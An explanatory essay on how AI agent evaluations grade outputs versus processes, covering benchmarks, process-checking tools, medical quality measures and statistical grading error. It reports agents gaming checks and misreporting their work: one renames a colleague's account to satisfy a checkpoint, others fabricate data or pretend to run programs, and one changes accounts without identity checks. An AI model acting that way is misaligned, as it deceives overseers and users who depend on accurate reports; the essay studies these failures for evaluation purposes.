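Software allows a cheaper check, because an evaluator can run it. The procedure in SWE-Bench, the set of bug-fixing tasks, works like this:

1. The evaluator takes a real project as it stood just before a developer fixed a bug, and gives the agent the code and a description of the problem.
2. The agent changes the code.
3. The evaluator runs tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. The agent's version has to pass them too.
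4. The evaluator also runs tests that passed before the fix, to make sure the agent has not broken anything else.

The agent succeeds only if its code passes every test. Suppose it has to fix a program that always calculates the end of a lease a day late. The new tests would check the program's end dates for some leases, while the old ones might check that it still calculates rents correctly. Nobody has to read the code, but tests can pass bad changes and fail good ones.

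Other test suites check larger jobs. Terminal-Bench, for example, gives agents tasks to carry out by typing commands on a computer, then checks the computer's final state. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports scores of 57.9% for Astra and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Developers also want code that others can maintain. When OpenAI ran Astra on another coding benchmark, it told the model to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and avoid unrelated changes. A test that only runs the program cannot show whether the model followed these instructions.

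### One tax memo under each method

A case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, shows how much the grading method can matter. A client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told Anna that she would meet this requirement on either date, but did not mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027.

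Suppose several evaluators grade that answer, and all of them read it correctly:

| Method | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Says that both dates qualify | Pass |
| Blind comparison | Better than an accountant's memo that gives the deadline | Probably a loss |
| Blind comparison | Better than a badly written memo that also omits it | Probably a win |
| Rubric, averaged | Ten criteria, including the deadline | 90% |
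| Rubric, all required | The same ten criteria | Fail |
| Acceptance by Anna | Answers her question | Probably a pass |
| Acceptance by a senior tax adviser | Safe to send to a client | Probably a fail |

If Anna sells in October, the agent's failure to mention the deadline costs her nothing. If the sale falls through and she doesn't find another buyer until September 2027, she could owe tax on the whole gain. On a gain of $250,000 taxed at 15%, that would be $37,500. Surge AI wanted to know whether agents notice problems that clients don't raise, so it counted the missing deadline against the agent. Someone testing whether an agent can answer a simple question about the rules could reasonably have passed the agent.

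### The case for grading outputs

One argument for grading outputs has four premises, each partly true: clients pay for the product, and a grade for the product favours no particular way of working, applies equally to people and machines, and costs less than a study of how the worker made it. The conclusion is that an evaluator who wants to know whether AI can do a job should grade what it produces.

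Freelance clients pay for a finished file, and most never learn how the freelancer made it. But clients who cannot judge the file themselves are also paying for confidence in it, and if they lose that confidence, they have to check the work. Fortune (2026) gives the example of two reports that the consulting firm Deloitte produced for government clients in Australia and Canada, both of which turned out to be full of fabrications.

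Reviewing outputs reduces the time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than professionals, who took an average of 404 minutes. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review a deliverable, and their calculation assumed the expert would then redo the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 did not win. The total was about 360 minutes per task (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. If the expert could keep 74% of the deliverables, the total would fall to about 219 minutes, half of it spent on review. A client who trusted the process enough to review less would save more time.

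Neutrality about method is valuable because people and agents work so differently. A grader who saw only the answers would not have penalised the motor-race agent for skipping the code tool. But that grader would also miss shortcuts, such as a copied bug fix.

Output grades aren't entirely neutral either, because somebody has to decide what a good output looks like. In the investment case, the judge rejects any figure more than about 1% from the expert's, which would be unfair to a worker who made different but defensible assumptions. The expert prevented this by stating the assumptions in the request, but choosing assumptions is part of an investment banker's job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their requests to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse.

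Grading outputs makes it easier to treat people and AI equally, because a grader can compare their deliverables directly, while few people leave a record of their process to compare with an agent's trace. But it is hard to hide who made each deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Graders who preferred human or AI work could have used these clues to favor it.

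The Remote Labor Index grades agents against a professional's deliverable for each project, so the human success rate is 100% by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would probably fall short on some projects, perhaps many. Without knowing how many, nobody can say how far an agent that succeeds on 15.8% of projects is from an ordinary freelancer.

Grading outputs has the clearest cost advantage over grading the process when a program can do it, as with code. Expert graders are expensive. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour, so 1,980 comparisons per model would take one person about a year of work. LLM judges are much cheaper, but the Center for AI Safety's judge more than doubled the success rates of the newest models it graded. Reading a long trace can also be expensive, but some questions are cheaper to answer from the trace than from the output. For example, a program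 can search an agent's log in seconds to check whether the agent opened every file in a security review.

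## How the process is graded, and when that misleads

To grade a process, an evaluator needs a standard for good work as well as a record of what the agent did. A log can show that an agent opened a file, but not whether it was the right file or what the agent should have done next. Evaluators have used four kinds of standard: milestones within a task, written rules, an expert's judgement, and the steps people take when they do the same work.

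### Checkpoints inside a task

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company with its own code repository, shared drive, project planner and chat system. Language models play the other employees. Each task is divided into *checkpoints*, which are milestones worth points. A checkpoint may require an action (copying a code repository), correct data (the right figures in a form) or contact with a colleague (asking the right finance director about an ambiguous question). Short programs check most of these by inspecting the company's files and websites or the agent's log, and a language model grades those that need judgement.

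An agent's score on a task combines partial progress with a bonus for finishing:

score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (1 if it passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns 8 of 10 points therefore scores 40%, while one that earns all 10 scores 100%. The best agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. This means it earned only about 26% of the points on the tasks it failed (2 × (0.393 − 0.303) ÷ 0.697), so it wasn't close to completing most of them. That model is now old, and current ones would probably do much better.

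Many of these checkpoints inspect an earlier output, as the process score in DeliverBench does, so a form with the right figures earns points no matter where the figures came from. An agent may also pass a checkpoint on an action without taking the intended action. One agent in the simulated company could not find the colleague it was supposed to question, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. A grading program that checked only for a message to someone with that name would have awarded the points.

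Checkpoints also take a lot of work to write. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours on the tasks, or roughly 17 hours each.

### Rules that can void a success

In some jobs, the employer has already written down how to do the work. τ-bench, a test of customer service, gives an agent the policies of an airline or an online shop and uses a language model to play the customer. The benchmark measures success mainly by checking whether the company's database ends in the right state.

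Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench, four times per task, and had GPT-5 judge each transcript on six yes-or-no questions:

1. *Policy compliance*: did the agent's actions follow the company's rules?
2. *Policy faithfulness*: was what it told the customer about those rules true?
3. *Execution consistency*: did it do what it said it had done?
4. *Data faithfulness*: did the prices, dates and other details it gave match the company's records?
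5. *Intent adherence*: did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
6. *Question fulfilment*: did it answer every direct question, or explain why not?

If the answer to any question is "no", a success counts as a failure. Cao and colleagues call this a *corrupt success*.

| Model | Shop, original success rate | Shop, after the gates | Airline, original success rate | Airline, after the gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
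| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The gates voided between 27% and 78% of successes, depending on the model and the company. In the shop, Mistral beat Kimi before the gates were applied but lost to it afterwards. Consistent success became rare. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% when it also had to pass every gate each time.

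Small failure rates compound when an agent must pass every gate, as they do with a rubric that requires every criterion. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of the six gates will pass them all only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The judge's mistakes compound in the same way, so Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the gates had voided, and agreed with the judge on about 95% of them. They started from errors the judge had reported, so they did not measure how many errors the judge missed.

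The output of a "corrupt success" was often bad itself, although the term suggests a good product with misconduct behind it. A customer-service agent's output includes its messages to the customer as well as the changed booking. False statements about policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations in the airline tasks, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. Mistral, for example, got refunds wrong and invented flight details. A grader could have caught these errors without grading the process, by comparing the messages with the company's policy and records. So part of the gap between the two success rates arises because τ-bench checks so little of the output.

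Other violations concern the process, such as making a change the rules forbid. The database check can miss these if the final state still matches the expected one.

### How much a broken rule matters

Cao and colleagues chose their six questions in advance. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, instead took the rules from each agent's own instructions. Their tool, AgentPex, works in three stages:

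1. It converts the trace to a standard format, together with the agent's instructions and a description of its tools.
2. A language model extracts explicit rules from the instructions and predicts which actions the customer's request will require.
3. Language-model judges compare the trace with the rules and the predicted plan, and score it from 0 to 100.

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces from τ²-bench, a later version of the same test. Of these, 58 came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a perfect outcome score. AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 of the 58, or 83%.

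In one such trace, a customer with seven flight bookings suspected that some clashed. The agent found the clashes and cancelled the two bookings she chose. AgentPex still gave it only 85 out of 100. The agent had broken its instructions four times by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. It had also remarked that her itinerary now made more sense, which broke a rule against subjective comments, and it had not looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations.

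Most customers would not mind the remark or notice the combined messages, yet combined messages account for 62% (449 of 723) of the violations AgentPex found in Claude's traces. The 83% figure therefore shows that Claude often departed from its instructions, but not that 83% of its apparent successes were unsafe or of poor quality.

A company may have a technical reason to ban combined messages, so breaking the rule could cause trouble that the test does not simulate. The other violations also vary in importance. Claude skipped the required calculator 11 times and did the arithmetic itself, in one case correctly adding $248 and $259. Sharma and colleagues ask whether skipping it is a fault or a sensible shortcut, and note that prompts rarely separate binding rules from advice. Failing to confirm a change, which Claude did 30 times, is riskier because a cancellation can fail without an error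 message.

In the most worrying violation, OpenAI's o4-mini changed customers' accounts seven times without first verifying who the customer was. The database would end in the right state if every caller was genuine, but an impostor could have had an account changed in the same way. The three models that Sharma and colleagues tested had similar outcome scores, between 37.5% and 41.4%, and this difference showed up only in the traces.

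A single score for the process has to weigh these violations against each other. Cao and colleagues' gates give them all the same weight, so misstating one rule voids a success just as issuing a forbidden refund does. AgentPex uses weights, but may penalise one mistake twice if its language model classifies the same instruction as two kinds of rule. Weights also depend on the evaluator's opinion. GPT-4.1, the motor-race agent that added up the final numbers itself, would have scored 92 with equal weights, but scored 84 because Gritta and colleagues considered that step especially important.

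### Experts who read the trace

An expert who reads a trace without a checklist can notice things that nobody thought to list. Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007) describe the same choice in medicine in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*. Reviewers who assess patients' case notes with a checklist agree with each other more often, but those who rely on their own judgement cover more aspects of care and can catch errors that the checklist omits.

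When Cao and colleagues read the 131 airline cases to check the judge, they also found faults in τ-bench itself. Some tasks did not account for legitimate ways to help the customer. Sometimes the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry out the action, and τ-bench recorded an accidental success. A program that only checked for broken rules would probably have counted these faults against the agent or missed them.

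Few evaluators have time to read many traces this closely. GPT-4.1's attempt at the motor-race question ran to more than 400,000 *tokens*, the pieces of text that language models process. That is roughly 300,000 words, or 20 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. An expert could skim much of it, since it includes web pages the agent had opened, but skimming could miss a fabricated step, which may be a single line.

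Most evaluators therefore give the trace to an LLM judge. Gritta and colleagues compared judges with human annotators on yes-or-no questions about traces. GPT-4.1 agreed with the humans on 95.6% of questions about tasks from an existing benchmark and 98.1% of questions about new tasks, while o3-mini agreed on 91.3% and 74.1%. Even with a good judge, people must still decide what to ask, and Gritta and colleagues found that ambiguous questions made the judge's answers less consistent.

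### Matching the steps of people and agents

An evaluator can also compare the agent's steps with those of people doing the same task. Wang and colleagues did this in October 2025 with 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three freelancers and four agents did each task, producing 48 human traces and 64 agent traces. The agents were OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

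A person's trace is divided into much smaller actions than an agent's, so the researchers first had to describe both in the same terms. Their software split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces that served the same goal and named each resulting step, such as creating a set of slides. The same model matched the person's steps with the agent's, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

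Wang and colleagues found that people and agents shared 83% of their steps, and that the shared steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time. Their more detailed breakdown gave a lower match of 74.6% across all pairs of a person and an agent. The match was 84.4% when they included only agents that reached the end of the task and people who worked without AI. The match between two people was 83.5%, so on this measure an agent that finished was about as similar to a person as another person was.

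People and agents differed much more in their results. Graded by checkpoints like those in TheAgentCompany, people had a success rate of 84.6%, while the agents ranged from 34.5% for OpenHands with GPT-4o to 53.0% for Manus. The gap was widest in engineering, where people averaged 91.7% and agents 25.0%, and smaller in writing, at 94.4% and 64.6%.

Two workers can take the same steps with different skill, but matching steps also made people and agents look more alike than they were. The step "Create a set of slides" covers both a person who arranges pictures in PowerPoint and an agent that writes a program to generate the file. When Wang and colleagues divided the matched steps into smaller ones, agents matched 34.9% of the steps of people who used programming tools and only 7.1% of the steps of people who did not. An evaluator could report almost any degree of similarity by choosing how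 finely to divide the work.

The names of the steps could also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent invented data, as one did for scanned bills it could not read, the name of the step often just repeated the user's instruction. A step might be called writing a program to extract data from five receipts when the agent had made up five entries. That step would perfectly match the step of a person who had really read the receipts.

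The recorded actions could still reveal that the agent had made up the figures, since they showed that it had never obtained any from the bills. Another agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports to use instead. This did little harm because the reports were public, but if the user's files had been private, the output could have contained the wrong data. In both cases, the trace was useful because it showed where the numbers came from, not because the agent worked the way a person would.

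All four agents are now old, so their success rates and how often they invented data are weak evidence about the agents available in late 2026. The problem with the method remains with newer models, because a step's name may still not show whether the agent did the step well or did it at all.

### The argument for grading the process

Gritta and colleagues argue that evaluators should always grade the process as well as the answer when agents do critical work, such as medicine or law. One reason is accountability. If a system of several agents gives bad legal advice because one of them relied on an outdated precedent, the advice alone won't show which agent to fix. They also worry that users will trust a plausible answer with no valid reasoning behind it, and that others will then build on its errors, as when scientists plan experiments around a faulty summary of the literature.

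They add that a process standard can outlast an answer. The correct answer to "Who chairs the company?" may change next month, but an agent should still look it up in a current source rather than rely on memory. Much of a checklist could therefore be reused after its answer key is out of date. Evaluators could also grade work that has no agreed answer yet.

To show that their approach was practical, Gritta and colleagues wrote 133 yes-or-no questions about how an agent should carry out 20 research tasks. Fifteen of the tasks came from an existing benchmark and five were new. They calculated a *compliance score*, the weighted percentage of questions to which the answer was yes:

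| Model | Compliance, 15 existing tasks | Correct answers | Compliance, 5 new tasks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 8 of 15 | 79.8 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 5 of 15 | 79.6 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | 44.3 | 6 of 15 | 39.7 | 2 of 5 |

The scores reflected a real difference in behaviour. On the motor-race question, o3-mini skipped the race calendar, made up race results and pretended to run a program. But it answered one more of the existing tasks correctly than GPT-4.1-mini did, despite a compliance score 26 points lower. With so few tasks, a difference of one answer means little, and the study cannot establish how closely compliance tracks accuracy. Gritta and colleagues expect the two to rise together, and advise evaluators to look closely at any trace where they diverge. The agent might have taken a shortcut or found a good method that the checklist's author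 had not considered.

### Objections

One objection to grading the process is that many tasks have several valid methods. One paralegal may read each lease from beginning to end, while another searches for the word "termination" and reads the clauses around it. A checklist based on the first paralegal's method would penalise the second for working efficiently. Gritta and colleagues tried to avoid this by accepting several tools for most steps, but their motor-race checklist still required the use of a program to add up a few small numbers.

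Evaluators can reduce the problem by forbidding bad methods instead of prescribing a good one. The rule "never enter a date from a lease you have not opened" allows both paralegals' methods but rules out guessing. However, evaluators can only forbid the shortcuts they think of, and few would have thought to forbid renaming a colleague.

It is also doubtful whether a machine should work the way people do. The agents Wang and colleagues studied wrote programs for nearly everything, including design. Writing a program to clean a table with 10,000 rows is faster and less error-prone than editing it by hand, as most people would. People often reread their instructions during long tasks, perhaps because they could not remember all the details. An agent that still has the full instructions in its context may gain nothing from rereading them.

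People don't all follow one procedure either. Those who handed a whole task to an AI tool shared only 40.3% of their steps with people who used no AI, though this figure comes from about three recordings. A better standard would be based on the purpose of each step. Checking a total against the original receipts catches mistakes no matter who made them, so an evaluator can fairly expect it of both people and agents. The grade shouldn't depend on whether the worker checks by eye or with a program.

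Another objection is that the agent's written reasoning may not describe what produced the result. In the case of the invented receipts, a grader who believed the agent's account would have given it credit for extracting the data. The remedy is to grade the recorded actions and check the agent's account against them. If the agent says it read a file, the log should show that it opened the file and what text came back.

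This works only if the evaluator can see the actions. Wang and colleagues had the full log for OpenHands. ChatGPT Agent and Manus displayed only their thoughts and screenshots, so the researchers had to infer the actions, partly from the thoughts they were trying to check. Even a complete log can leave out a mistake in reasoning. An agent could misunderstand a clause in a lease and still open the right file, quote the right sentence and enter the right date. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gates would miss such an error.

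Cost is a much weaker objection to grading an agent's process than it once was. AgentPex checks a trace in about 139 seconds for about two cents, plus the cost of extracting the rules once for each set of instructions. Recording people is harder. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, or only about $1,200 for 48 recordings, but few law firms would allow recording while a paralegal had clients' files open, and workers who agree to be recorded may not be typical.

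Evaluators will often have traces for AI agents but not for the people they are compared with. If an evaluator voids an agent's success because it skipped a check, but can't tell whether a paralegal skipped it too, the comparison will favour the paralegal. Process grades can still help evaluators compare agents with each other or find out why one failed. To compare agents with people, an evaluator has to apply the same rules to both.

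### How well process predicts results in medicine

A good process grade is evidence of good work only if the steps it rewards lead to better results. Medical researchers have studied this link for decades, and some prefer process measures because results are a poor guide to the quality of care.

In *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001), Jonathan Mant argued that process measures are more sensitive than outcome measures to differences in quality. A hospital's death rate also reflects how ill its patients were, how it collected the data, and chance. Mant and Hicks had compared the two kinds of measure for heart attack treatment in *Detecting differences in quality of care* (1995). *Assessing the quality of care*, a commentary on their work, concluded that process measures could quickly reveal small but important departures from good practice.

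For example, if a drug reduces deaths from 10% to 8%, and two otherwise identical hospitals give it to 90% and 60% of their patients, their death rates will be 8.2% and 8.8%. Researchers would need about 34,000 patients from each hospital for an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. They would need only about 30 patients from each to detect the difference in how often the hospitals give the drug.

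Lilford and colleagues argued that health authorities should not reward or punish hospitals based on outcomes. They cite modelling in which more than half of the hospitals with the worst care had death rates in the normal range. Adjusting for how ill patients are doesn't solve this, because researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. Hospitals can also learn from a process measure what to improve, though good performance on one process may not predict good performance on another. In 20 maternity units, Lilford and colleagues found no correlation between how well a unit followed one evidence-based standard and how well it followed others.

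In a later Dutch study, *On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (2021), Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues used the weak link between process and outcomes to argue for the opposite policy. They compared measures such as prompt treatment, correct use of antibiotics and number of operations with outcomes such as deaths, complications and infections. Their public data covered breast cancer, bowel cancer and hip replacements from 2011 to 2018, at an average of about 78 hospitals a year.

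Only 27 of the 204 relationships they tested were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about ten. In 16 of the 27, hospitals that did better on process or structure had better outcomes, and in the other 11 they had worse ones. When the researchers averaged each hospital's figures over several years to reduce noise, 10 of 38 relationships were significant, 8 of them in the expected direction. Measures with the strongest scientific support did no better in the yearly data, where 12 of 106 relationships were significant, six in each direction.

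Earlier studies had mixed results. Salampessy and colleagues describe one American study of heart conditions and pneumonia in which 31 of 39 relationships were significant, although the process measures predicted only small differences in deaths. In two American studies of surgery, only 1 of 21 relationships was significant in one and 1 of 16 in the other. They concluded that patients should not use process measures to find the hospitals with the best outcomes.

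The treatments may still work despite these findings. If each hospital in the drug example treated 500 patients a year, and the share receiving the drug typically varied by ten percentage points between hospitals, the correlation between drug use and deaths would be only about −0.16, even with no other differences between hospitals, because chance variation in deaths would hide most of the benefit. Infection rates can also affect treatment, since a hospital with many infections may become stricter about antibiotics. And hospitals may exaggerate their figures when their reputation depends on them.

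So Lilford et al. and Salampessy et al. can both be right, because they want the measures for different purposes. A regulator checking whether doctors gave the right treatment should look at the treatment, but a patient choosing a hospital can't assume that people recover best at the one with the best process scores. The choice also depends on scale. According to *Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare*, outcomes become less informative, and process measures relatively more useful, as the evaluation narrows from a whole health system to a hospital or a single doctor.

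Evaluators of AI have an advantage over these researchers because they can often check an agent's output directly, whereas many things besides treatment affect patient outcomes. The link between process and output could therefore be stronger than the link between treatment and survival. The evidence so far suggests a moderate link. When Sharma and colleagues scored how well agents followed the rules for their replies, failed traces averaged 57 out of 100 and successful ones 70. In a random pair of one failed and one successful trace, the failed one would have the lower score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

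Clinical trials have shown that some medical processes work. *Assessing the quality of care* warned that process measures are valuable only where such evidence exists, and that much of health care lacked it. The rules in an agent's instructions have seldom been tested this way, but an evaluator can test one by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the required step and comparing the outputs. Wang and colleagues tried something similar on a very small scale. After they showed an agent how a person had handled the scanned bills, it read the bills one at a time and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. The same kind of help made no difference to an agent that could not navigate to the files it needed.

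## What random error in output grades does to an estimate

Evaluators who see only the output will get some grades wrong. Most evaluators report pass rates, and even random mistakes make the differences between pass rates look smaller than they are. Mertens and colleagues think grading mistakes add noise to their results without shifting them much, which is right for averaged ratings when the mistakes are random, but not for pass rates.

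### Error in a rating

Suppose a grader scores a large number of lease tables. Each score can be written as

grade = true performance + error

If the error is pure noise, unrelated to how good the table is, how long the leases are, or anything else, the average grade is unbiased.

The same is true of a slope, which measures how much the grade changes when something else changes. An evaluator who wants to know how much accuracy falls as leases get longer can calculate

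slope = cov(length, grade) ÷ var(length)

Here var (*variance*) measures how much a quantity varies, and cov (*covariance*) measures how much two quantities vary together. The grade is true performance plus error, so its covariance with length is cov(length, true performance) + cov(length, error). If the error is unrelated to length, the second term is zero, and on average the evaluator gets the same slope as with perfect grades.

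Error does spread the grades out. If it is unrelated to true performance, the two variances add up, and *reliability* is the share of the total that comes from true performance:

reliability = var(true performance) ÷ var(grade)

Suppose true performance has a variance of 100 and the error in the grades also has a variance of 100, so reliability is 0.5. If lease length explains 40% of the variance in true performance, it accounts for 40 of those 100 units. It still accounts for 40 units of the variance in grades, but the grades have a total variance of 200, so R² falls from 40% to 20%.

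The precision of the slope depends on the variation that length doesn't explain, which rises from 60 units to 160. The evaluator therefore needs about 2.7 times as many tables (160 ÷ 60) to estimate the slope with the same precision, compared with twice as many for a plain average.

Hausman (2001) contrasts this with error in the explanatory variable in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*. If the evaluator had graded the tables perfectly but measured the leases badly, the estimated slope would be too flat, and adding more tables wouldn't fix it. Hausman calls this flattening the "Iron Law of Econometrics". In research on how much schooling raises earnings, it often makes the estimate 25% to 33% too low.

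An evaluator can estimate reliability by having two people grade the same work independently. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their grades equals the reliability. Averaging several grades raises reliability. With three graders per table, the error variance in the example falls from 100 to 33, and reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But agreement between graders can make the grades look more reliable than they are, because hidden defects and lucky guesses affect every grader's score in the same way. For example, two graders may both accept a plausible wrong date.

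### Error in a pass or fail

Unlike the error described so far, error in a pass/fail grade depends on true performance. If the work is good, the only possible mistake is to fail it, and if it is bad, the only possible mistake is to pass it.

Let *a* be the false-pass rate, the share of bad work that the grader accepts, and *b* the false-fail rate, the share of good work that the grader rejects. If a share *p* of the work is good, the grader passes (1 − b) of that share and *a* of the rest:

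observed pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

With a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 10%, the formula gives:

| True pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 100% | 90% |

If a grader fails 10% of correct outputs and passes 20% of incorrect ones, a model that never makes a mistake appears to fail one task in ten. Two models whose true pass rates are 80% and 60% appear to be 14 points apart instead of 20, because the grading errors shrink every difference to 70% of its true size (1 minus the sum of the two error rates). At a true pass rate of 67%, the two kinds of error cancel out, so an evaluator can get one model's pass rate right and still understate progress from one model to the next.

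If *a* and *b* add up to 1, good and bad work pass equally often, so the grade gives no information about quality. If they add up to more than 1, bad work passes more often than good work.

Researchers often relate pass rates to other factors with a *logit* model, which uses the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) showed in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting* that an ordinary logit model gives biased estimates when some outcomes are in the wrong category. In their simulations, error rates as low as 2% could cause significant bias even in large samples.

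Small error rates distort an estimate most when nearly all work passes or nearly all fails. If both error rates are 2%, a true pass rate of 99% appears as 97%, so the measured failure rate is 3%, triple the true rate.

Hausman and colleagues also showed that a researcher can sometimes estimate the two error rates from the grades themselves, as long as the rates add up to less than 1. For example, if the pass rate levels off at 90% on even the easiest tasks, false fails may be the reason. But the researcher has to assume correctly how the true pass rate changes with task difficulty, since the AI may really fail 10% of the easiest tasks.

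Differences shrink evenly only if the error rates are the same for all the work being compared. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, tested this by comparing American households' survey answers about whether they received food stamps with official records. They found that even the direction of an estimated effect can be wrong when errors are related to the factors under study. In every case they examined where errors were related to those factors, corrections that assumed otherwise made the bias worse.

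### Ratings with a cut-off

Many evaluators collect ratings on a scale and then report the share above a cut-off. This share can be biased even if the errors in the ratings are symmetrical.

Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution and 90% of the work is above the cut-off, which puts the cut-off 1.28 standard deviations below the average. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, their standard deviation is 1.41 times that of true quality. The cut-off is then only 0.91 of the ratings' standard deviations below the average, and 82% of the ratings are above it. The share falls because more work lies just above the cut-off than just below it, so random error pushes more work down across it than up.

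The same error turns a true pass rate of 10% into 18% and one of 60% into 57%, but leaves 50% unchanged. A single set of ratings could therefore give an unbiased average but a biased pass rate.

### A survey of 60,000 ratings

Mertens and colleagues report a pass rate of this kind. They had GPT-4 pick out the tasks in the government catalogue O\*NET on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of each task, limited to about 150 words and containing all the information needed. In one, the till has failed and a waiter has to write out three bills for a table of five. In another, a hotel manager needs a weekend rota that uses no more than 760 hours of labour.

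The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, could use up to 700 words per answer. The raters were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each rated five models' answers to the same example and was not told that AI had written them. The researchers dropped raters who failed more than one of four attention checks or gave contradictory or very repetitive answers. In all, they discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

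Raters scored how a manager would view each answer:

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers with at least the lowest score in the row |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Needs substantial or complete rework | 100% |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing | Not reported |
| 7 | Usable as it is, minimally sufficient | 60.0% |
| 8 | Usable as it is, as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Usable as it is, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

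An answer passed if it scored 7 or more. Raters also estimated how long the task would take a person, and the median was 2.75 hours.

The pass rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. In the logit model, each tenfold increase in duration lowered the log-odds of passing by 0.27, which would take a pass rate of 60% down to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues calculated a larger drop, 1.08, from data on research and software tasks that Kwa and colleagues published in 2025. That drop would take 60% down to about 34%.

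Their main conclusion depends on this difference. If the slope is steep, a modest improvement in AI can take it from nearly always failing at a whole class of tasks to nearly always succeeding, which they call a "crashing wave". If the slope is flat, success rises gradually on short and long tasks alike, in a "rising tide". They concluded that progress looks like the latter. For the leading models, the pass rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they project pass rates of 88% to 97% on most of the tasks by 2030. All 41 models are now more than a year old, so current ones would probably score higher.

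Random error flattens slopes in pass rates, so the rising tide could be partly due to grading errors. That depends on what mistakes the raters made, how common they were, and whether they were related to task length.

### Whether the raters' mistakes cancel out

The survey's design makes some grading mistakes less likely because each example contained the information needed to answer it. Raters did not have to look for missing documents, such as a lease. In the restaurant example, two groups shared a $12 plate of calamari at half price, so each owed $3. One model charged each group $6, and the rater could catch the error from the request alone.

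Other checks took more work. One model's hotel rota listed a total of 514 hours, and a rater had to add up 35 figures to confirm it. The total was correct, but a rater who took it on trust would also have accepted a rota whose actual total was over the limit. Mistakes like this make ratings too high, while raters who dislike an unfamiliar but valid approach make them too low. There is no particular reason for these errors to cancel out.

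The survey can't settle the matter, because each answer received only one rating. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), which used 45,796 ratings from the same survey to test LLM judges, points out that when a judge and a worker disagree, nobody can tell which is wrong. Even after adjustment, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings, which could reflect poor judges, noise in the workers' ratings or both.

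Lyu and Thompson also estimated the reliability of an occupation's average rating by splitting the ratings into halves and comparing them. The reliability was only 0.093, where 1 is perfect, so the ranking of occupations mostly reflects which tasks, models and raters happened to be in the sample. This figure does not measure the reliability of a single rating, because it could be low even if every rating were accurate, if occupations differed little in true performance.

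### Whether mistakes depend on the task or the model

Answers to long tasks are probably harder to check. Suppose the true pass rate is 70% for short tasks and 50% for long ones, and raters wrongly fail 10% of good answers to both. If they wrongly pass 20% of bad answers to short tasks but 40% of bad answers to long ones, the observed pass rates will be 69% and 65%, a drop of 4 points instead of the true 20.

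The same person also supplied both the rating and the duration. Someone who knows the job less well might miss defects and misjudge how long the work takes, which would link the two errors. The slope is even flatter, at −0.17, when Mertens and colleagues compare tasks only within the same occupation, but that comparison does not separate careful raters from careless ones.

The attention checks offer some evidence about carelessness. Mertens and colleagues fitted their model separately to raters who had passed all four checks and raters who had failed one. If the second group made more random mistakes, their pass rates should show flatter slopes:

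| | Passed all checks | Failed one check |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds per year of model release date | 0.414 | 0.336 |
| Change in log-odds per tenfold increase in duration | −0.272 | −0.275 |

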